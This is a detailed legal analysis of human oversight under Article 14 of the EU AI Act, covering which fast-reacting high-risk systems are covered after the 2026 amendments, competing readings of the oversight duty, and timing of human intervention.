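# Human oversight of high-risk AI under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and whether fast-reacting systems can comply

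## Which fast-acting AI systems the oversight duty covers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires manufacturers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. For many systems, this means giving a trained person enough information and time. Some systems act too fast for that. For example, a camera system can watch the space around an industrial robot and slow or safely stop the robot when it detects a person. It has to react in a fraction of a second, and if it misses somebody, a supervisor is unlikely to notice and press a button before the robot's arm reaches that person.

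The example comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which treat the camera system as a safety component, one of the main grounds for high-risk status. This classification does not settle whether the oversight duty binds the system's manufacturer, or under which law. The EU changed the rules on this in July 2026.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and divides its duties between two main actors, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. For a physical product, the provider is usually the manufacturer. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system, such as a factory or hospital, and it assigns oversight to a particular person, the overseer. The European Commission points out that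 a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

Much fast automation falls outside the Act because it is not AI in the legal sense. Under Article 3(1), an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output. A fuse does not do this, nor does a relay that trips at a fixed current.

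### The product route and the meaning of "safety component"

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first, in Article 6(1), has two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation (normally a "notified body") checks it before it goes on the market. Most AI in household appliances does not meet both conditions, so it is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

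Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it follows the relevant technical standards in full. According to the Commission's draft, the AI system remains high-risk even if the manufacturer takes this option. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, high-risk status alone does not require a manufacturer to hire a notified body where the product law leaves the choice open.

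Most disputes about fast systems will be over the meaning of "safety component". Under Article 3(14), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. The original Act left "safety function" undefined. Under the amended text, in force since 27 July 2026, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce safety risks to people or property. Providers set the intended purpose through their instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so they have considerable control over this part of the test. According to Recital 7 of the amending regulation, legislators made the change because the old wording risked covering more systems than the Act's risk-based approach could justify.

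The same regulation added three paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes AI that serves only non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance. Paragraph 1b greatly narrows that exclusion, because it counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety as a safety component, whatever purpose its maker states. Under paragraph 1c, if a product needs an outside assessment solely because of other risks, such as interference with radio signals, the second condition for high-risk status is not met.

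Paragraph 1b matters most for fast systems because a controller that adjusts a process many times a second is often sold as an optimiser and may never have had a safety purpose. The European Commission's draft gives the example of AI that tunes the combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. The AI is a safety component if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The draft treats lane assistance in cars and software that times the closing of lift doors the same way. It counts timing and latency errors as malfunctions, alongside wrong outputs and gradual drift. A correct action that comes too late can therefore be enough to make a system a safety component, provided the possibility of failure is more than theoretical.

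Article 3(14) protects persons and property, but paragraph 1b mentions only "health and safety". It is therefore somewhat unclear whether the oversight duty covers an optimiser whose failure could wreck expensive equipment without hurting anyone.

### The listed uses

The second route, through Article 6(2) and Annex III, depends on what the system is for. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Only listed uses count, though the Commission can amend the list by delegated act (a legal act it adopts under powers given by the legislature). In most of these areas, a decision can wait minutes or days for a person to review it. Almost all the fast physical systems fall under one entry, critical infrastructure, which covers safety components used to manage and operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of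 water, gas, heating and electricity.

The European Commission's examples show that the boundary of this entry is hard to draw. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on the Commission's AI Act help site, includes AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights, but excludes a platform that only analyses traffic flow. For electricity, it includes anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but excludes anomaly detection whose findings a human operator checks. The difference between these two is hard to see. The page also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, for instance at 15-minute intervals, on the grounds that there is no direct link between the forecast and the potential harm, although it says a malfunction could affect the stability of the grid.

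Most of the excluded electricity tools have a person or an independent safety system between the AI and the grid. One of them, an incident detector, does not act by itself and only gives the control centre more options, according to the page. An AI that opened a breaker or disconnected customers within milliseconds would leave no time for a person to intervene. It would seem to belong in the high-risk class, at least where no independent system catches its errors, although the page's electricity examples include no such controller.

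Adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the Annex III part of the European Commission's draft. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. Article 6(3) exempts some systems within the listed uses, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and there the human role can help show how limited the task is. A bare requirement that somebody be involved is not enough. This is not easy to reconcile with the grid examples, where the operator's check appears to be part of the reason for the exclusion. The most likely explanation is that the operator changes what the component does, and therefore whether it has a direct safety function. A provider relying on that argument would want the operator's check to be substantive.

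### Later dates, and a long tail of older products

The 2026 amendments left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but delayed the high-risk requirements. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. The European Union justified the delay by pointing to missing technical standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist.

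Products already on the market get more relief than these dates suggest. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and recital 39 of the amending regulation applies this test to the type and model, not the individual unit. A manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a new medical device in the spring of 2028 can therefore keep making and selling that model after August without meeting Article 14, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. For some years, hospitals and factories may use two similar fast devices side by side, only one of which had to meet the oversight requirement.

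### Sections A and B of Annex I

Article 14 does not apply to every AI system that is high-risk under the product route. Whether it applies depends on which of Annex I's two sections covers the product, and this matters a great deal for fast machines.

Section A contains product laws built on a common EU model, including those for medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in these products, and the product's conformity assessment covers compliance with them. Section B contains the laws for cars, aircraft, trains and several other kinds of transport. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in these products from nearly all of the Act. Only the classification rule in Article 6(1), a provision on real-world testing, and a group of final articles that amend the sectoral laws still apply. The rules on regulatory test environments apply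 only once the sectoral laws have incorporated the high-risk requirements. A lane-keeping system can therefore be high-risk under Article 6 without Article 14 binding its maker.

The oversight requirement is supposed to reach Section B products indirectly. When the Commission writes detailed rules under the sectoral laws, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new aviation provisions, which insert this instruction into seven articles of the civil aviation regulation. The instruction has no deadline, and the phrase "taken into account" lets the Commission decide that an aircraft system needs something different.

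Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when the amending regulation moved it to Section B, along with the camera system in the robot cell. The terms are stricter than those for aircraft. The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These acts must reflect the relevant requirements of the AI Act, including those in the section that contains Article 14, and provide a level of protection consistent with the Act. They must also cover quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's own requirements for products start to apply.

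Recital 42 justifies the move on the grounds that two regulations applying to the same machine could overlap, that machinery has its own technical character, and that a single sectoral rulebook is simpler to follow. This argument suits machine builders, who already assess the crushing and cutting hazards of a robot under machinery law. It would be odd for them to assess the software that prevents those injuries under a separate regime with its own vocabulary.

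A trade union would have two reasons to object to the same text. First, the oversight duty no longer applies directly to machinery, and its replacement depends on delegated acts that the Commission has until August 2028 to put into effect. If they come late, machinery could have a gap that medical devices would not. Second, the list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. Under the AI Act, a factory using a high-risk system would have had to assign its oversight to competent and trained people. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses those who make and sell machines, so this protection would have to come from workplace safety law. This second problem would remain even if the Commission met its deadline, and it affects the person overseeing the system, on whom Article 14 relies.

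### Article 2(13) and medical devices

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but a new provision could reduce their duties under the AI Act too. Article 2(13) allows limits on specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including the oversight duty in Article 14, for high-risk AI under the product route. The sectoral law must give protection equivalent to or higher than the duty in question, and the limit must not lower the overall level of protection under the AI Act. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying the systems, the duties and the extent of any limit. The Parliament and the Council can object to these acts within three months.

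Much medical AI may be affected. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities, repeats the two conditions of the product route: AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a third-party assessment (MDCG, 2025). That excludes most devices in the lowest risk class, which manufacturers certify themselves, but devices that automatically dose a drug or deliver a shock are well above that class. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as high-risk.

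The Commission may well find the AI Act's risk-management duty largely redundant for medical devices, because the Medical Devices Regulation already obliges manufacturers to manage risk throughout a product's life, reduce use errors, and fit alarms to certain devices. Limiting Article 14 would be harder to justify, since the device rules contain no similarly worded general requirement that a person be able to oversee an AI system and intervene in it. The Commission could conceivably limit the article in part, for example by relying on the device rules for alarms and usability while keeping the AI Act's provision on automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Removing the whole article would be hard to reconcile with the second condition.

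For a device that acts faster than its user, the terms of any such limit on Article 14 could matter more than whether one exists. Medical device law generally puts safety by design ahead of warnings and user vigilance. If the Commission accepted that approach as equivalent protection, a manufacturer could more easily argue that a built-in constraint that the AI cannot override performs part of an overseer's role. Until the delegated acts appear, a manufacturer planning for August 2028 has to assume that Article 14 applies in full.

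### Where the fast systems end up

Algorithmic trading is the most obvious fast-acting use of AI that the oversight duty does not cover. Trading programs place and cancel orders far faster than anyone can follow, but the financial entries in Annex III concern the creditworthiness of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. Trading programs do not qualify as high-risk through the product route either, because they are not safety components of regulated products, and the Commission's draft in any case does not count purely financial loss as endangerment. EU financial-markets law has its own rules for trading algorithms.

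| How the oversight duty applies | Fast system | What decides the matter | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly, under Article 14 | AI in medical devices, such as automatic drug dosing | The device needs a third-party assessment; Article 2(13) may later limit the duty | 2 August 2028 |
| Directly, under Article 14 | Safety components in electricity supply | The AI has a direct safety function; most forecasting and warning tools do not | 2 December 2027 |
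| Directly, under Article 14 | Safety components in road traffic, such as traffic-light control | The AI's output affects safety on the road directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Through sectoral law | Machinery, such as the safe stop in a robot cell | New rules under the Machinery Regulation must reflect the AI Act's requirements | By 2 August 2028 |
| Through sectoral law | Cars, such as lane assistance | The Commission must take the requirements into account in new vehicle rules | No fixed date |
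| Through sectoral law | Aircraft | The Commission must take the requirements into account in new aviation rules | No fixed date |
| Not at all | Algorithmic trading | Neither Annex I nor Annex III covers it | None |

### What providers have to work with

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a standard, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider without one must show compliance without that presumption. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and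 that the standards bodies missed the deadlines of April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The rest, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

The gap matters for products in Section A, where some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products on the basis of standards. For high-risk AI, the amended Article 43(3) allows this only if the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications (a substitute that the Commission can adopt) that cover all of the Act's high-risk requirements. Manufacturers therefore cannot use this route while no standard or common specification covers oversight. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, complying with those under the AI Act will give machine builders the same presumption of conformity.

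Official guidance is also unfinished. The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance-software vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, but the final text does not seem to have appeared by early December. The draft predates the amendments by two months, so it does not reflect the transfer of machinery, though its reading of "safety function" matches the one the legislature later adopted. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

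These guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. A provider who wants to know what adequate oversight looks like for a system that acts in milliseconds needs the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, which Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue. The Commission wrote in May that it was preparing guidance on the high-risk requirements during 2026, but this too appears not to have been published yet. Further guidelines, on fitting the AI Act's duties into the risk and quality systems that manufacturers already run under product law, are due by 1 August 2027, one day before the deadline for the delegated acts under Article 2(13).

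## What Article 14 requires, and whether a person must be able to stop every action

A provider whose system comes directly under Article 14, such as a maker of automatic drug-dosing devices, must satisfy five generally worded paragraphs. The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces them as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The paragraphs do not mention speed or explain what a provider should do if a system can cause harm before its overseer has time to respond.

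### The five paragraphs

The main duty is in paragraph 1, which requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their human-machine interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". It refers to the systems and their period of use, not to individual outputs or actions, and has no exception for systems that nobody could oversee effectively.

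Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise" risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management and accuracy. It therefore adds to those safeguards and cannot excuse a weak design. Universiteit Leiden (2026) reports that Melanie Fink, who wrote a commentary chapter on Article 14, similarly warned in a podcast against using a human in the loop as an excuse to relax other safeguards.

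Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build measures into the system, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For an insulin pump, a cap on the dose would be a built-in measure, and a rule that a nurse checks the pump's records at every shift would be a measure for the deployer. Either way, the provider must identify the measures before selling the system, so it cannot leave the hospital to work out how to oversee the pump.

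Paragraph 4 lists five things the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The overseer can still do most of them, at least in part, when the system acts too fast for anyone to respond.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What remains possible with a very fast system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | The overseer can learn the limitations before use and look for patterns across many actions |
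| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | This still applies, though the point is aimed mainly at systems that advise a person |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Usually only after the action, from displays and logs |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The overseer can decide against using it; reversal depends on whether the effect can be undone |
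| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state | The overseer can stop later actions, but not the one already under way |

Not every system needs all five in full, according to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a paper by computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers. They infer this from the words "appropriate and proportionate", which call for a case-by-case assessment. They also find the list poorly structured, because the stop button is very specific while the duty to enable an understanding of the system's limitations is vague. Of the many psychological effects that can weaken oversight, paragraph 4 names only automation bias, and it does not mention the system's input. That omission could matter for a fast controller, because an overseer who cannot see that a sensor has failed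 may not notice until the system has acted on the false reading.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. No other part of Article 14 makes human approval a condition for acting on an output. If the first four paragraphs required a person to approve every output, much of paragraph 5 would be unnecessary.

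### Recital 73, the instructions for use and the deployer

Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law but do not bind anyone by themselves. *Recital 73*, the one on human oversight, is reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu and is more helpful to makers of fast systems than Article 14 is. It calls for measures that guarantee, where appropriate, that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and responds to its human operator. Under the recital, a constraint therefore counts as an oversight measure even though no person acts when it takes effect. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", which suggests that oversight can be adequate even if the overseer rarely steps in.

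Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, the system's accuracy and limitations, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. If a device can act before anyone could respond, the provider should state this plainly in the instructions. An overseer who believes the stop button will prevent a wrong action by such a device lacks the understanding of its limitations that Article 14(4)(a) requires.

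Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As Sterz and colleagues note, the Commission's 2021 proposal mentioned overseers' competence only in a recital, and the Council and the Parliament made it a binding requirement.

The deployer cannot make up for a design that leaves no time to respond, since no training enables a nurse to react within a few milliseconds. Assigning an overseer anyway could also do harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports Fink's warning that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

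### How the wording developed

The EU's thinking on oversight goes back to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed to advise it. In its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the group described three models:

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
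- **Human on the loop:** a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- **Human in command:** a person oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and decides when and how to use it.

The group also wrote that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The Commission's white paper on AI (2020) went further and included constraints imposed at the design stage among its examples of human oversight. One such constraint would make a driverless car stop operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable.

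The 2021 proposal for the AI Act dropped the three labels and set out duties instead. The legislators kept much of its Article 14 but softened parts of it. The overseer must now understand the system "properly" rather than "fully". The legislators also added the word "proportionate" to paragraph 4 and a requirement that oversight measures be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context. But they made the stop function stricter by requiring that the system come to a halt in a safe state.

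In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed an exception to the stop function for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The exception would have suited many fast safety systems, but the final text does not include it. The wording alone does not show whether the legislators rejected the exception or thought "appropriate and proportionate" already covered it.

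### Gates, switches and the GDPR

People often use "in the loop", "on the loop" and "human oversight" interchangeably. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the terms by what the person causes. Someone is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. Someone is on the loop if the process runs by default but they can prevent, change or override the result.

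A small design change can move a person from one role to the other. The person is a gate if the system waits for approval before it acts, and a switch if it acts unless somebody vetoes the action within a set time. These are neighbouring levels on a widely used scale of automation, although in the second design the system acts when nobody responds.

Baum and Laux use the distinction to compare Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Read most naturally, it requires a gate, meaning that somebody has to take part in the decision. A clerk who approves every output without looking at it might satisfy the wording without protecting anyone.

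On their account, Article 14 requires a switch that works. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and intervene where necessary, and whose position allows them to reduce the risks substantially. Adding an approval click would therefore not be enough. The system also does not have to wait for approval each time it acts, since waiting would make many protective devices useless. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, similarly reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present.

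The Court of Justice may well look beyond formal roles to the influence people actually have. Baum and Laux cite its *SCHUFA* judgment, where it held under the GDPR that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If the Court took the same approach to Article 14, a provider would gain little from naming an overseer who had no real influence.

A person may be able to override a system without being able to override each of its actions. According to Baum and Laux, a person on the loop can exert influence before, while, or after the system acts. Their example is emergency braking in a car. Nobody can correct the braking as it happens, but a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand.

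However, Baum and Laux regard a constraint set in advance as ordinary design if nobody can revisit it during the system's life. They also leave open whether any particular form of advance control is human oversight, since that depends on whether it meets their definition of an overseer. They say they aim to provide a general taxonomy, not to interpret the Act's terms.

### What makes oversight effective

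The Act does not define "effectively". Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Somebody who can only watch does not have this power, nor does somebody with a stop button that does not work.
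- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could use the power to override it to make the results worse.

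According to the paper, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. This helps explain why it is unfair to use the overseer as a "liability sponge", who takes the blame without having had the power to prevent the failure. Paragraph 4 and Article 26 cover these three conditions fairly well, but the Act contains little about intentions.

Time pressure threatens several of the conditions. Sterz and colleagues point out that an overseer who has only seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and that someone may be unable to press an override button that works only for a split second. They argue that such a button would give the overseer no causal power over that action. They also describe an overseer who hits the stop button by reflex when a factory robot is milliseconds away from injuring a worker, and they count this as a real decision. It may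 be one, but it would almost certainly come too late to prevent the injury.

The four conditions do not settle whether a person must have power over every action. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on the context, and do not try to specify that threshold. They count reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's parameters as oversight, along with intervening while it runs. An overseer might therefore have considerable power over how often wrong actions occur without having any over a particular one.

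### The argument that some fast systems cannot lawfully be sold

A strict reader of Article 14 could argue as follows:

1. Paragraph 1 requires effective oversight and has no exception for cases where it is infeasible.
2. Oversight is effective only if a person can prevent the harm.
3. Some high-risk systems can do harm before any person can act.
4. Therefore, providers cannot lawfully sell those systems in the EU.

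Some published work partly overlaps with this argument. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14(4) for naively assuming that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk AI agents should not be deployed until they can meet the conditions for effective oversight. Both papers are about software agents that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, not fast physical devices. The objections and replies below are mostly readings of the legal text and cite published views where relevant.

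Paragraph 1 does not expressly allow for infeasibility. The best argument that it does so implicitly relies on the opening of paragraph 4, which introduces the five abilities as the way to implement paragraphs 1 to 3 but requires them only "as appropriate and proportionate". If a provider achieves effective oversight through these abilities, and needs them only so far as they are appropriate, the qualification also affects what paragraph 1 demands. The word "commensurate" in paragraph 3 supports the same reading.

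The strict reader has good replies. Proportionality determines how much oversight a system needs, and a dangerous, highly autonomous system presumably needs more. The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to measures the provider builds into the system. If the provider cannot build in a suitable measure, paragraph 3 still requires it to ensure oversight through measures the deployer carries out. If neither type works, the provider has not ensured oversight.

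Other readers of the Act give this some support. Sterz and colleagues describe effectiveness under paragraph 1 as a minimum level that oversight must reach. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, calls human oversight a prerequisite for compliance. The first premise therefore holds, so a provider cannot escape the duty by showing that oversight is difficult. But this does not settle what effective oversight consists of.

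The second premise, that a person must be able to prevent the harm, is the weakest. Article 14(2) says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise *risks*, and Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A person can therefore reduce a risk without being able to prevent every instance of the harm. Suppose an insulin pump gives slightly too much insulin one night, and the overseer notices in the morning and lowers the maximum dose. The overseer did not prevent the first error, but has reduced the risk for every later night. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

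To "minimise" a risk does not always require an overseer who can stop a dangerous action. A strict reader could disagree, because to minimise a risk is to reduce it as far as possible, but what is possible depends on the system. If nobody could respond in time, real-time intervention cannot reduce the risk, and the provider has to find other ways to reduce it.

Paragraph 1's reference to the period of use also counts against the second premise, because it suggests that people oversee a system over time rather than output by output. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on employees' pay rises. The overseers check that the overall results stay within a defined level of parity, without examining individual decisions.

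Under paragraph 4(d), the overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output. The quoted phrase seems to concern individual cases, which supports the strict reading, but it is attached to the decision not to use the system, and overriding and reversing are listed as alternatives to that decision. A doctor who decides that a device is unsuitable for a patient has made a decision in a particular situation, even if the doctor could not override the device once it was running. Point (e) is also satisfied by interrupting the system, and sets no time limit for doing so.

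Recital 73 also supports the proportionate reading, since its oversight measures include constraints that the system cannot override. A strict reader can answer that the system should also respond to its operator under the recital, so a constraint alone is not enough. The strict reader can add that a recital cannot create an exception that the article lacks. Both answers seem right. A fixed limit can make human oversight easier or less critical, but a person still has to oversee the system.

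In the pay example, the employer can correct an unfair decision later. But if a device's first wrong action could kill someone, an overseer who can only prevent the second is too late to help the victim. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that agents whose actions are irreversible need mechanisms for real-time intervention. The mechanisms it lists include limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. A person would normally set these limits before the action, so part of the control can come earlier even when the harm is irreversible.

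Some systems leave no time to respond to a particular wrong action, but people can still act earlier by deciding whether to switch the system on, under what conditions and with what settings. The third premise, that nobody can act before the harm, leaves out these decisions because it covers only the moment of the wrong action. Gaube and colleagues describe several layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, a person corrects single outputs before they cause harm. In a "systemic" layer, people such as developers look at behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In a "compliance" layer, others enforce legal and contractual duties.

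Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue that control in advance is compatible with Article 14(4). In their proposal, a person sets rules, values and limits for an AI agent before it starts, inspects its behaviour afterwards and then revises the rules. They do not think this replaces real-time intervention. To satisfy points (d) and (e), they rely partly on tripwires and hand-offs, which call in a person when the agent reaches a limit or becomes too uncertain. This part of the argument does not apply to a device that has to act within milliseconds, because the device cannot wait for a person and would need an automatic response at that point.

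Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems made up of several interacting models or agents. They list as an open question what regulators or designers should do where meaningful oversight cannot be achieved. Their layers show that people can influence a fast system in more than one way, but they do not show that this influence will always be enough.

If the first three premises were true, the conclusion would follow, because a provider has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems before it sells one. But if speed alone made Article 14 impossible to meet, the Act would in effect prohibit many of the safety components it was meant to regulate. That would be strange, because the Act lists prohibited practices in Article 5, and fast protective devices are not among them. It classifies safety components as high-risk so that companies can sell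 them once they meet certain requirements.

The strict reader can reply that the Act would prohibit only the use of AI for these functions, so a manufacturer could still sell a conventional relay. This is a fair point where conventional technology works equally well. But where an AI device would prevent more injuries, keeping it off the market would increase the risks that paragraph 2 is meant to reduce. A provider who relies on this argument should have evidence that its device is safer.

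The proportionate reading fits the text better. Article 14 requires that a trained person be able to meaningfully reduce the risk during the period of use, but not that a person be able to stop every action. A fixed limit and an off switch that nobody would ever have reason to press would probably not be enough.

The strict reading is still persuasive in one situation, where a single wrong action could cause severe harm and no decision about use, setting, warning or later correction would let a person reduce that risk appreciably. The provider of such a system has no effective oversight measure to offer. Paragraph 1 makes no exception for it, and the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" cannot reasonably remove the duty entirely.

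The proportionate reading also carries the risk that a provider will document settings and reviews that nobody takes seriously. Baum, Kiener and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could become "oversight theatre", in which visible records make the system look controlled without changing what it does. A provider therefore has to show which risk each human action reduces, and by roughly how much.

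### Who decides, and what a wrong answer costs

Who first judges the provider's argument depends on the product. A notified body will check high-risk AI medical devices against Article 14 before they go on the market. For safety components in the electricity supply, Article 43(2) lets the provider do the assessment itself. A maker of grid controllers could therefore adopt the proportionate reading and start selling without any outside body accepting it.

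Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products already on sale, can examine the documentation later. If they find that a system does not comply, they can require the provider to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects these authorities to follow the Commission's guidelines on classification. They will probably also follow the Commission's future guidelines on oversight.

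An authority has no obvious way to test whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. Checklists can miss whether oversight works. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that a regulator can see that a deployer has assigned and trained somebody, but not whether that person could override the system. At least one part of the question is easier to test with fast devices, because engineers can measure how much time the device leaves for a person to respond.

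A harmonised standard would help providers by giving them a presumption of conformity, but Sterz and colleagues note that a court may still have to decide whether the oversight was effective under paragraph 1. They see a risk that the standards bodies will produce standards that fail this test. The way these bodies work has also drawn criticism. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

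The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what Article 14 means, but it usually interprets a law only when a national court refers a question to it. Since the high-risk requirements do not apply yet, a ruling on fast systems is probably years away. Until then, a provider has to choose an interpretation and be ready to defend it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The same limits apply to deployers who breach Article 26, for instance by assigning oversight to somebody without the necessary training or authority. Having to withdraw a widely used device from the EU market could cost its maker more than the fine.

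## The time a person needs to intervene and the time the system leaves

Whether a person can stop a wrong action depends on two lengths of time. The time to harm runs from the first detectable sign of the wrong action to the last moment anyone can prevent the harm. The intervention time is how long a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act, plus how long the system takes to respond. Engineers can measure or estimate both.

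### The steps of an intervention

Suppose an AI system controls the chlorine dosing at a waterworks, and a faulty sensor makes it add too much. An intervention would go through these steps:

1. The fault becomes detectable, because a second sensor downstream shows chlorine rising.
2. An alarm sounds when the reading passes a set limit.
3. The operator notices the alarm.
4. The operator works out that the dosing is wrong, and not the second sensor.
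5. The operator decides to stop the dosing pump.
6. The operator presses the stop button.
7. The pump stops.

The operator prevents the harm only if:

*alert delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + system response < time to harm*

The time available to intervene starts when the fault becomes detectable, not when it occurs. If the chlorine is already close to a dangerous level when the second sensor picks it up, little time remains before harm, however slowly the fault developed.

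Nuclear safety analysts have long used a similar calculation. *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012), from the Electric Power Research Institute and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets it out for fires at nuclear power plants. An action is feasible if it takes less time than is available. The available time ends when the action would no longer help, typically because the damage is irreversible. The guidelines also define a time margin, which is the spare time divided by the time required. If operators have 270 minutes for a task that takes 35, the margin is about 670%. The guidelines do not let analysts count on an action unless an alarm, reading or other cue would prompt it.

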